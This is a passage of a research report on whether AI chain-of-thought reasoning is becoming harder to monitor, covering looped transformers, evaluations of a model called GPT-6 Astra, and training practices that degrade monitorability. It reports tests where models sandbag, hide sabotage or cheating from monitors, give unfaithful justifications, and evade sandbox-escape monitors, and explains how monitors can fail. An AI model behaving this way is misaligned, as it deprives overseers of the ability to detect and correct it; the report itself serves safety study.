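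A recurrent-depth model, also called a looped transformer, still produces tokens but does more computation before each one by running some of its layers several times. The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018, and Geiping and colleagues revived interest in it in early 2025 with a model called Huginn. According to *Looped Transformers*, a survey by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), Huginn's opening layers read the text in, a core of four layers runs repeatedly with the same weights, and the closing layers turn the result into a token. The core also receives a fixed representation of the original input in every round. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of rounds during training so that the model would work with different numbers of rounds after training.

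Huginn still produces a token after its last round, so looping only multiplies the depth by the number of rounds. But one way of saving memory would remove this limit. Transformers cache the activations of earlier tokens so that they don't have to recompute them. Normally, an early round on a new token can use only what early rounds computed for earlier tokens. Geiping and colleagues also proposed letting the rounds share a single cache, so that an early round could use what a late round computed for the previous token. Sheffield and colleagues point out that depth would then grow in proportion to the number of tokens, as it does in Coconut. An engineer could make this change just to save memory, without intending to hide the model's reasoning.

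Korbak and colleagues named both designs as threats in July 2025. At that point the benchmark scores for both were unremarkable.

### What happened at larger scale

Since then, researchers have trained looped models on far more data. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) notes that Ouro, a looped model from ByteDance, was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. It is unclear whether looping is worth the extra computing power, because running one layer twice takes about as much as running two layers with different weights.

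On current evidence, looping improves reasoning more than it improves prediction. Le and colleagues report an experiment by Saunshi and colleagues that compared a model with 24 distinct layers to one that ran a block of 12 layers twice, both trained on 250 billion tokens. The looped model scored higher on mathematical word problems (34.3 against 29.3) but predicted text less well, with a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40, where lower is better. This would fit the idea that distinct weights store facts and extra steps help combine them.

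Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained models that ran their core one, two, four or eight times. They found that running a block r times was worth about r^0.46 distinct blocks. Four rounds therefore count as 1.9 blocks and eight rounds as 2.6, although the computation rises fourfold and eightfold. Their looped model with 410 million weights performed like an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as one with a billion. By this measure, a developer who has enough memory for more weights should add them instead of looping.

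The results are better for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small share of their weights for each token and include many of today's largest models. *SMELT* (2026) finds that looped versions reached the same quality with 6.8% to 10% less training compute, and that their advantage grew with scale. The runs were small by the standards of leading developers. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed and notes that a result of this kind rests on proprietary data and architecture. Still, a 10% saving that grows with scale is worth a lot of money to a company that spends billions on training.

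*SMELT* concerns bounded looping. For unrestricted feedback, the most relevant result is *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), from a team that includes several Microsoft researchers. Their model combines each token with the final activations from the step before and feeds both into the first layer. It still writes ordinary text, but a much wider channel now runs alongside it. Wang and colleagues note that this doesn't increase the total depth of the computation, because writing 10,000 tokens with 100 layers takes a million steps either way. However, the computation no longer has to pass through the text to continue from one token to the next.

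Training such a model is awkward because each position needs the final activations from the previous one. To avoid processing the text one token at a time, Wang and colleagues run the model over the whole text as usual, shift the final activations along by one position, combine them with the tokens, and run the model over the whole text again. Each extra pass takes as much compute as the first, so they use extra passes only in about the last quarter of training. When they trained with only one and two passes, the feedback became unstable if it ran for longer than it had in training. Using three passes for 3% of the batches kept it stable for as long as they tested it, though they don't know exactly why three are enough.

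The finished models had 1 billion weights and trained on up to 400 billion tokens. They matched or approached ordinary models trained on about one and a half times as much text. After further training to follow instructions, the best version scored 73.1% on a set of school mathematics problems, against 68.4% for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text and 70.1% for one trained on a trillion tokens. But because of the extra passes, training that version on 400 billion tokens took as much computing power as training an ordinary model on 600 billion, which cancels most of the apparent saving in training. The method still produces a better model from the same amount of text, and that model needs less than 1% more computing power per token to run.

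Before instruction training, the models also often wrote less when the feedback was on. This suggests that their activations carried some of what they would otherwise have written out, an early sign of the move away from readable reasoning that overseers fear.

### Why developers might switch

The usual argument for latent reasoning is that activations have far more bandwidth than text. A model that chooses among 100,000 tokens passes on at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits, at each step. Its final activations might consist of 8,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 128,000 bits. Reasoning through text therefore uses less than 0.1% of that capacity.

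That figure exaggerates the loss. It measures capacity rather than useful information, and much of what the activations contain may serve only to choose the next word. The cache also keeps the activations that earlier tokens produced, so information left out of the text isn't lost. But as Wang and colleagues explain, only layers above the one that produced a result can read it. The model therefore has to write out an intermediate result, or work it out again, before the early layers can use it. This is a smaller handicap than the comparison of bits suggests, but it is enough for a wider channel to improve scores.

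The growth of reinforcement learning also makes a switch more attractive. In pretraining, the text already exists, so a transformer can learn from every position at once. This efficiency is a large part of why transformers displaced older recurrent networks. A model that feeds its activations back has to process the positions in order or use approximations like the one above. But in reinforcement learning, the model has to write its attempts one token at a time anyway, so processing positions in order is much less of a disadvantage. Developers once used perhaps a hundred times as much computing power for pretraining as for everything afterwards, but xAI's 2025 announcement of Grok 4 implied that the two had become about equal.

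But reinforcement learning also has a parallel stage. After a model has written its attempts, the training procedure often has to calculate how likely a newer version of the model would have been to write the same tokens. An ordinary transformer does this for all the tokens at once. A model with latent feedback would first have to rebuild its chain of activations step by step. Wang and colleagues suggest shortcuts but have not tried any of them, and nobody knows how well latent feedback would work with the kind of training that now produces the best reasoning models. Research on looped transformers is further along. Le and colleagues describe a method that rewards a 2.6-billion-weight version of Ouro across all its rounds instead of only the last. The method raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 71.6% to 86.0%.

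### Why they might not

Recurrent networks have been hard to train for decades. When a network applies the same weights repeatedly, small errors can grow with each round, and so can the signals that training uses to adjust the weights. Huginn's training sent those signals back through at most the last eight rounds. *Truncate or Not?* cites work showing that such shortcuts reduce the benefit of each loop, although the computing power they free can more than make up for that. Wang and colleagues needed several measures to keep their feedback under control, including adding noise to the activations in training so that small deviations would do less harm later. Text offers some protection against such errors because choosing a token rounds the model's state to one of a fixed set of symbols, so a slightly wrong activation usually leads to the same word.

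Training data is another obstacle. The internet is full of proofs, worked examples and arguments in words, but it has no examples of reasoning in activations. A latent reasoner therefore has to develop its own methods, while training on the available data pushes it back towards reasoning in text. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect when the models' reasoning shortened less after instruction training. They suspect this was because the training examples came from ordinary models that wrote everything out. Training a model on its own latent reasoning might preserve the shorter style, but they left that for later work.

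Text is also useful because tools accept it, other agents read it, and engineers use a model's written reasoning to find out why it failed. A model that reasons in some very different form has to translate if its final answers must be in words or code. Saving a conversation also becomes harder, because the words alone no longer determine the model's internal state. Wang and colleagues could closely recover that state with three or four passes over the saved text, after which the model's most likely next token matched the original at 99.88% of positions. But investigators who could not run the model, like those who studied the July attack, would have only transcripts, which would leave out much of the information passed from one step to the next.

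None of these obstacles looks permanent, but together they make some changes much more likely than others. Running layers two or three times is fairly well understood and may already justify its extra compute in sparse models. Full latent feedback works in a small model, where its benefits have roughly offset the added training compute, but it has not yet been tested with reinforcement learning. Sheffield and colleagues note that developers have so far added serial computation by having models write more, rather than by making them deeper.

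One finding does shorten the likely warning time. In the previous section's scenario, a developer would need at least six months to train and release a replacement. But Wang and colleagues start from an ordinary, partly trained model and add the feedback late, so a developer who had made the method work at scale could convert a model already well into training.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. Citing a person with knowledge of Astra's development, the site said the technique would make such models reveal less of their thinking. This wasn't necessarily a serious problem in Astra, according to the report, but it had caused concern within OpenAI about what would happen if developers took the technique further.

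Safety researchers were alarmed. Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped write both the Korbak paper and the one by Sheffield and colleagues, wrote that this might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. He understood that the amount of hidden reasoning was probably limited, and mostly feared that OpenAI would next scale it up until models reasoned almost entirely in activations. The alarm was greater because OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was also an author of the 2025 Korbak paper, which had asked developers to weigh and document exactly this kind of decision. Constantin's (2026) news article on the dispute, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, focused on Pachocki's two roles.

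Pachocki replied within hours, saying he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" set off by confused reporting. He said the depth of computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's main model of 2023. This ruled out anything like Coconut, which would have increased the depth hundreds or thousands of times. Some of the critics took back their strongest statements.

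But the reply compared Astra only with a model more than three years old, and OpenAI has published the depth of neither. Sheffield and colleagues point out that depth in open models had barely grown since GPT-4, with Kimi-K3 as a very recent exception. They think OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors and Pachocki's statement would still be true. In the 100-layer example, that would raise the limit from 100 steps to 200 or 300, out of a million. That is still far from neuralese, but Sheffield and colleagues equate even a doubling with years of normal growth in depth.

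Astra's written reasoning became shorter and harder to monitor, as the next section describes, and people disagree about whether looping contributed. OpenAI says it didn't. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, an essay published a few days after the release, attributes the change to other causes, including models' growing ability to work things out without writing. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, also doubts the connection. According to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese translation of the post, Raschka argues that stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they need less written reasoning. GPT-5.6 Luna used 80% more tokens than its sibling GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concluded that Sol was harder to interpret.

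This is a good explanation of why the text got shorter, but looping may also have had an effect, because extra depth would also let a model do more before it has to write. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear and think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. The obvious test would be to train the same model with and without loops and compare how well monitors can read each. Only OpenAI could do that for Astra, and it has published no such comparison.

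### Could depth creep upwards?

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, wasn't too worried about a model with twice as many effective layers as GPT-4, but he thought the risk of sliding towards a large number of loops was very serious. A looped model is easier to deepen than an ordinary transformer because the number of loops is a setting, which some designs let developers change after training. To deepen an ordinary transformer, developers have to add new layers, store their weights and train them.

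Researchers are also starting to treat the number of loops as one more thing to optimize. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) gives a formula for performance that includes the number of loops alongside model size and amount of data. *Truncate or Not?* cites a finding that, for a model of fixed size, the number of loops should rise along with the training data as computing power grows. A developer who followed that advice would add loops with each generation without ever deciding to make its models harder to oversee.

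The poor return on extra computation sets some limit to this. Schwethelm and colleagues estimate that going from two rounds to four doubles the computation in the looped layers but adds only about 38% to their value, and that the next doubling has the same return. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* also cites a result that, when developers can choose model size and data freely, more looping at the same depth makes a model strictly worse. The pressure to add rounds should be strongest where memory is scarce or where tasks depend heavily on reasoning, as most of the tasks leading developers now want their models to do.

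If developers only added loops, models would take a long time to reach unrestricted latent reasoning. Going from 200 hidden steps to a million takes just over twelve doublings, and each one doubles the computation needed to produce a token. But safety arguments could fail much earlier, as soon as a model can do one dangerous task without writing. A developer could also jump straight to a depth that grows with every token, by sharing a cache between rounds or feeding the final activations back into the model. Either change could leave the number of layers and loops unchanged, so a company that reported only those numbers would not reveal it.

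## Is the chain of thought already revealing less?

The newest models reveal less in their chain of thought than models did a year earlier. Tests published up to March 2026 suggested that monitors could learn a lot from most models' reasoning, and that models had little control over what they wrote there. Monitors could learn much less from the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, and the model had much more control over what it wrote. It could also solve far harder problems than earlier models without writing out any reasoning. Part of the decline probably comes from the same progress that makes models more capable, and part may come from training choices that developers could reverse.

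### The reassuring results before Astra

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) and the accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, cover 13 evaluations of monitorability in 24 environments. Few people had tried to measure monitorability before. In each evaluation, a model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The researchers know the right answer, so they can score the monitor.

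In some tests, researchers change something about the task, for example by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the model's answer. In others, they use problems with few possible solutions, such as a math problem that can be solved only with certain theorems, and ask the monitor which solution the model used. In the rest, they ask the monitor to predict something they can measure independently, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

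The score, called g-mean², multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = (share of true cases the monitor flags) × (share of false cases it clears)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 of 100 runs. A monitor that flags nothing is right 80% of the time, but its g-mean² is 0 × 1, or 0. A monitor that flags everything also scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. A monitor that catches 18 of the 20 bad runs and clears 72 of the 80 good ones scores 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81.

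Tests that add a hint are harder to score, because a model's answers vary from run to run and some apparent effects of the hint are due to chance. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the data in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, along with a better way to filter out these chance effects. OpenAI later used this method for Astra.

By this measure, most leading models were fairly easy to monitor in late 2025. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Models were harder to monitor on a test of whether their reasoning shows that they are telling users what they want to hear. They were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, and OpenAI could get more information from them by asking a follow-up question, such as whether they had used the hint. The reasoning a model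 wrote before answering the follow-up helped the monitor more than the answer itself.

OpenAI tracked monitorability through two of its largest training runs and found little change, apart from a rise in the early steps. Many researchers had feared that reinforcement learning would make reasoning less informative. OpenAI warned that it had tracked only two runs and that much larger ones might turn out differently.

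The effect of model size was more concerning. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning tasks. A small model that reasoned at length could match a large one that reasoned briefly, and the small one was easier to monitor. Choosing the small model takes more computing power and gives up a little capability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The result already suggested that stronger base models would need to write out less of their reasoning.

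In March 2026 OpenAI reported on a different property, CoT controllability, which is how well a model can change its chain of thought when told to. The test, CoT-Control, has more than 13,000 tasks. Each combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. Low scores are reassuring because a model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning probably can't keep a plan out of it either. Scores were low even when researchers told the models that someone was monitoring them. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell quickly with more training after pretraining and with longer reasoning. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time.

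As late as May 2026, Taylor described oversight as "pretty decent" and said that AIs that deliberately did bad things could usually be caught.

### Astra's control over its own reasoning

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that came with the model, measures how often models follow instructions about their reasoning. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. OpenAI compares chains of similar length because short ones are easier to control and Astra writes less than its predecessors, so comparing overall averages would exaggerate the change. The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction.

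In one example, OpenAI gave the models a physics problem and told them to alternate uppercase and lowercase letters throughout their reasoning. Much of GPT-5.5's chain of thought was about whether to comply, and it then didn't. Sol switched to symbols but never alternated case as instructed. Astra alternated case throughout while working through a correct calculation.

In another example, OpenAI asked models a trivia question and told them to think about anything except the question. In its chain of thought, Astra described a sunlit desk with a mug on it, and it still answered correctly. This may be less alarming than it looks, because a model can recall a fact without any reasoning. There may have been no hidden reasoning behind the answer. Still, a monitor reading the description would have learned nothing about how Astra reached its answer.

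AISI found the same pattern in its own test, where Astra followed the instruction on 93% of samples and Sol on 48%. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) brought together the institute's results from testing models before release and concluded that many of the properties behind monitorability were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. This finding applies only to models that testers had explicitly told to leave content out, and the report has no figures on how often models do so in real use.

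Astra's reasoning is also a little harder to read. In the system card, AISI describes it as more compressed than Sol's or GPT-5.5's. People can generally understand it, but more of its phrases have no clear meaning. AISI expects some of these would make sense with more context. It also has preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes less legible in the later turns of a long task.

### What monitors can still catch

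OpenAI tested three kinds of monitor on Astra, both in ordinary conditions and after instructing the model to carry out a sabotage task secretly.

| What the monitor sees | Ordinary tests, compared with Sol | When testers told Astra to hide sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Worse at most lengths, with a smaller gap for longer reasoning | Astra evaded it much more often than Sol did |
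| Actions and outputs only | Better | Caught much more than the monitor that read only reasoning |
| Everything | Worse at most lengths | A highly sensitive monitor caught nearly every case |

Astra scored better with monitors that see only actions, but just part of that gain is encouraging. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored as easier to monitor because it hid them less skillfully. In two others, the difference came from monitors misjudging Sol. OpenAI did find real improvements in two tests, where Astra's final answers disclosed more about what had influenced them.

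Most of the decline in ordinary conditions comes from Astra writing less. Its chain of thought is more often empty or nearly empty, or leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. At the medium reasoning setting, where its chains are much shorter than Sol's, Astra scored lower in almost every test. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, the gap largely closed in three tests, including one in which the model secretly works on a harmful side task. This shows that Astra's long chains are informative, but forcing it to write more when it would otherwise write little might not produce equally informative chains.

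The gap remained in two tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions. In both, the researchers' change to the task shifted Astra's answers, but Astra justified them in its reasoning on grounds that seemed unrelated to the change. In the terms of the first section, this reasoning is legible but unfaithful, and adding more text would not fix it. When Astra cheated on impossible coding tasks, it also tended to describe its actions in milder terms than Sol did. OpenAI doesn't think this was necessarily deliberate.

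Monitoring was weakest against sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. A destructive command looks bad in any log, but a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model intended it, so a monitor depends heavily on the reasoning. OpenAI told Sol and Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A specialized monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly 100% of Sol's deliberately wrong answers but less than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which sees the full record, caught close to none from either model, so its failure on this test predates Astra. OpenAI says it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably.

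Nearly all of these results come from tests in which someone told the model to hide something. In one exception, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system but did not ask it to evade monitoring. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack until the researchers told Astra that such a monitor was present, after which it caught substantially fewer. A monitor with the full record still caught them all. In the sandbagging test, merely mentioning the monitor made no clear difference.

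The most important good news is that Astra apparently can't disguise reasoning it needs to write down. OpenAI asked it to secretly solve math problems during ordinary programming work, using problems that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra solved them, but a monitor looking for irrelevant mathematics detected it every time, and OpenAI found no sign that it could conceal necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. Astra has become much better at controlling or omitting text it doesn't need, but the previous section's distinction between having to write and tending to write still seems to hold.

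Monitors have also kept working outside such tests. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, a post for METR, Rein (2026) observes that the year's real incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning and logs, and that current systems still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehavior. In one case Rein links to, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

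OpenAI also points out that Astra seems to misbehave less often than Sol. Across 54,218 replayed coding tasks, its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. But if Astra's misbehavior is harder to see, some of the drop could be misbehavior that the monitor missed. Tests of monitorability have a similar problem. Astra's score on one of them fell when OpenAI prompted it to be less monitorable, so a deceptive model could distort the measurement.

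### Claude, Gemini and what outsiders can test

Comparable figures for other companies' models are scarce, partly because developers often hide the full chain of thought. OpenAI's 2025 comparison could include only models that expose it, so it covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two Chinese open-weight models but no version of Google's Gemini. The same difficulty affects tests of OpenAI's own models. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had to compare Astra's reasoning with GPT-5.5's because it had no access to Sol's. In AISI's tests of Astra on long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing.

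The best recent evidence on Claude is about its actions. In AISI's December report, as 凤凰网 describes it, researchers had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor had access to the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 actually carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The rate was 32% for an unidentified newer model that AISI calls DERWENT.

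The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to take part, so only about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape (0.36 × 0.45). AISI was also testing a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions. The test didn't measure whether Claude's chain of thought is getting less informative. But it shows that action monitoring, the obvious fallback if the chain of thought stops being useful, may be weakening too, and that the problem isn't confined to OpenAI.

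### How much can a model do without writing?

Safety cases based on readable reasoning depend on what a model can't do without writing out its reasoning, so researchers try to measure what it can do without it. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Redwood Research tested models on 43 benchmarks while preventing them from writing a chain of thought. The researchers estimated how long each task would typically take a person. A model's no-CoT time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-5.5's was about three minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

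To find the horizon, researchers fit a curve to a model's successes and failures. In its simplest form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^a)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon and a is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a one in two chance of success. When a is small, the success rate falls gradually around the horizon. In one fit for Astra, with h at 18.7 minutes and a at 0.55, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person a minute and a half, and about a third of the time on tasks that take an hour.

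Before Astra's release, AISI measured the horizon on competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems during training and remembered the answers, which would inflate its figure. According to ifeng (凤凰网), the December report gives about 40 minutes for Astra and no more than about 6 minutes for any model tested before it, based on how long a strong competition student would need.

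*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up to Redwood's work, ran Astra on 37 benchmarks from the same collection. It estimated a time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because the tests had become too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, leaving too few failures to show where it starts to fail. A curve fitted to only the 31 short-answer benchmarks gave an implausible two and a half hours. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them, and got 18.7 minutes.

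A reader of the post objected that nothing in the data supported the assumption of zero. The reply was that Astra does badly even on some short puzzles, so it would surely fail at much longer versions. That seems reasonable, but the typical estimate ranges from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours depending on the number and length of the imaginary benchmarks. According to the post, the 16 benchmarks with usable individual horizons have a median of only two to three minutes, about the same as GPT-5.5's overall figure. That median understates the change because it leaves out the tests on which Astra does best. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is also very uncertain, with a range from under a minute to 62 minutes.

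The raw scores, which don't depend on any curve, show a large improvement. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its scores were an average of 19.5 percentage points higher across all 37. The biggest gains came on tasks where each step needs the result of the previous one. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles, the score rose from 28% to 92%. On a test where each lookup determines the next, it rose from 63% to 100%. Sudoku improved only from 25% to 31%. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers gave Astra a different prompt, which helped it answer without reasoning.

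Three sources of evidence therefore point to a large jump, including OpenAI's own tests, in which Astra could do many more tasks without a chain of thought than its predecessors. If AISI's figures are about right, Astra's horizon is 8.6 times as long as Sol's. At one doubling a year, that increase would have taken just over three years, but Sol was already in public use two months before Astra came out.

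The follow-up also found that meaningless text can help. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to a competition math question, Astra's score rose from 77% to about 89%, still with no reasoning. A likely explanation is that each extra token gives the model another place to do calculations in parallel. Such text would give a monitor no information, even though it helps the model solve the problem.

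The ability to do half an hour's worth of mathematics without writing it down has unclear implications for safety. In the comments on the post, one reader argued that even four minutes is enough for a person to wonder whether to escape and which harmless-looking actions would help, and that an agent on a long task could do this repeatedly. Another thought 15 to 60 minutes was too little for real long-term planning or for evading good monitors, provided the companies were competent, but found the trend extremely worrying.

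The disagreement is largely about whether a model can combine short stretches of hidden reasoning into longer ones. An ordinary transformer can't do this easily, because it has to pass long reasoning through text. An agent could store partial results in its files or commands, but a monitor with the full record would see them. A horizon measured on mathematics may also be a poor guide to the horizon for planning, since Astra's horizons on individual benchmarks range from 15 seconds to more than two hours.

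### Which stages of training make the difference?

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), whose authors include Korbak and Pachocki, examines how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models affect no-CoT capability and controllability.

Reasoning without a chain of thought improved as the base model's perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gives the actual next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, roughly as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The formula is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token.

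A better predictor would plausibly need to write less, because people leave out steps when they write. A textbook may go straight from a problem to its answer, and a model can predict that answer well only by remembering it or working it out internally. Pretraining repeatedly rewards both. If this is why better predictors write less, developers can't easily avoid it, because the purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity.

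OpenAI found that some changes to the architecture also improved no-CoT reasoning. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. This seems to contradict the March study, in which further training made models less controllable, but both findings could hold if the effect depends on what the training rewards and what the data contains.

OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, since a model may have either one and never use it to hide anything. But it concludes that together they suggest that models are becoming harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

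Pachocki had reached much the same conclusion in September. His *An Alien Mind* says that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing". He attributes this to better pretraining, which makes models smarter without written reasoning, and to models' growing ability to manipulate their own reasoning. A third cause he gives, which the two proxies don't capture, is that models now mix reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so the reasoning is less separate than it was from text that is graded in training.

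### Can developers undo the decline?

Whether they can do so depends on how much of it comes from general capability. The evidence for that explanation is strongest for reasoning without a chain of thought. Horizons for this kind of reasoning have been growing since 2019, years before anyone trained long chains of thought, and their link with perplexity suggests that they will keep growing as base models improve.

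But steady progress doesn't explain why the horizon grew so much so quickly. Astra's base model may have been an unusually big step forward, or memorized problems may have made the jump look bigger than it was. *Astra is hard to monitor* notes OpenAI's view that recurrent depth has done minimal damage so far, but says there is still "dark matter to explain". Extra depth would explain the large gains on step-by-step tasks, but so would a model learning to use its existing layers better.

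The rise in controllability is more likely to be reversible. In Astra, unlike in earlier models, controllability rose especially during reinforcement learning. Greater capability alone doesn't obviously explain that, which suggests that something in the training changed. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct grading pressure on the chain of thought, and quite confident that architecture doesn't account for the rise. But its statement about architecture covers only controllability. OpenAI also found that controllability rose together with no-CoT ability, which some architectural changes improve, according to the November study. Architecture could therefore have had an indirect effect.

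That correlation is also a reason to doubt that the rise can be reversed. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning doesn't need the text, so it can write anything there. Controllability would then result from no-CoT ability, and changes to reinforcement learning wouldn't help much. This explanation would fit the answer with the sunlit desk and the finding that control fades in very long reasoning. It fits the physics problem less well, since Astra kept alternating letters while writing out a calculation that it seemed to be using.

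The length of the chain of thought is the factor developers can control most directly. They could run the model at higher reasoning settings, or stop encouraging short answers in training, and pay for the extra tokens. In OpenAI's tests, this would address a large share of Astra's decline if the longer chains were as informative as the long ones Astra writes now. But the model would still be just as able to work without long chains.

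The evidence suggests that developers could recover some of what they have lost, but that each generation of models will be able to do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Pachocki thinks the difficulties are "not necessarily insurmountable", and hopes for progress from a better understanding of how training objectives interact and from monitors that read activations as well as text. 凤凰网 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign of the trend reversing by itself. OpenAI is trying to find out whether future training runs can produce a model with Astra's abilities and much lower controllability, which would be good evidence that training caused part of the problem. If the next generations decline as much as Astra did, the company expects to soon have much less confidence that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehavior.

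## Which training practices make the chain of thought less informative, and can training repair it?

Developers can make the chain of thought less informative without intending to. Grading the reasoning can do this, but so can grading final answers, rewarding the wrong thing, penalizing long reasoning or training on documents that describe monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic have both graded reasoning by accident. In small experiments, researchers have reversed part of the damage, but in models far weaker than the leading ones.

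### Why developers leave reasoning ungraded

Suppose a model in training writes in its reasoning that it will fake a result and then does so, and a grader that reads the reasoning lowers its reward. The model can avoid that penalty either by no longer faking results or by no longer writing about it. The second may earn more reward, because a faked result can still earn the reward for finishing the task. If the grader checks only results, writing down the plan doesn't lower the model's reward, so training gives it no direct reason to leave the plan out.

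This is why Guan and colleagues write that OpenAI aims to avoid "strong optimization pressure" on chains of thought. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that rewarding only results can even make reasoning easier to monitor as a side effect, though training on very hard problems brought almost no gain. But reinforcement learning can also give models more control over their reasoning, as the previous section described.

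The best-known evidence against grading reasoning comes from *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. GPT-4o, a weaker model, was very good at spotting cheating on programming tasks by reading the reasoning of OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. But a model penalized during training for whatever the monitor catches can learn to keep cheating without revealing it in its reasoning.

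In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues trained a small model with 7 billion weights to pass the programming tests it could see while evading a monitor of its reasoning. The trained model cheated in 86% of attempts, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. They picked this version because it hid its failures well, so these figures show how bad the damage can get rather than what is typical.

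### Grading only the answers

Baker and colleagues proposed that developers who want to punish bad behavior use graders that see only the output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can still make the chain of thought less informative, for two reasons.

Training can make a model's reasoning less informative even when the grader sees only the answers, for two reasons. First, the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to make its answers look safe may start to make its reasoning look safe too. Second, the answer depends partly on the reasoning that precedes it. Harmless-sounding reasoning makes a harmless-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer also reinforces the reasoning. Drori and colleagues tested a remedy for each problem, and the remedies gave a better combination of monitorability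 and task performance than ordinary training.

This kind of spillover is harder to avoid than direct pressure, because developers can stop showing reasoning to graders but can't stop grading answers. Anwar and colleagues also cite work by Hadida and colleagues in which the resulting obfuscation carried over to tasks not used in training.

### Rewarding the wrong thing

A reward is misspecified if it favors something other than what the task asks for. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, studied what this does to reasoning that nobody grades. They trained three open-weight models on three tasks, once with a correct reward and once with a wrong one:

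- In the first task, the prompt set a word limit, and the wrong reward favored answers that exceeded it.
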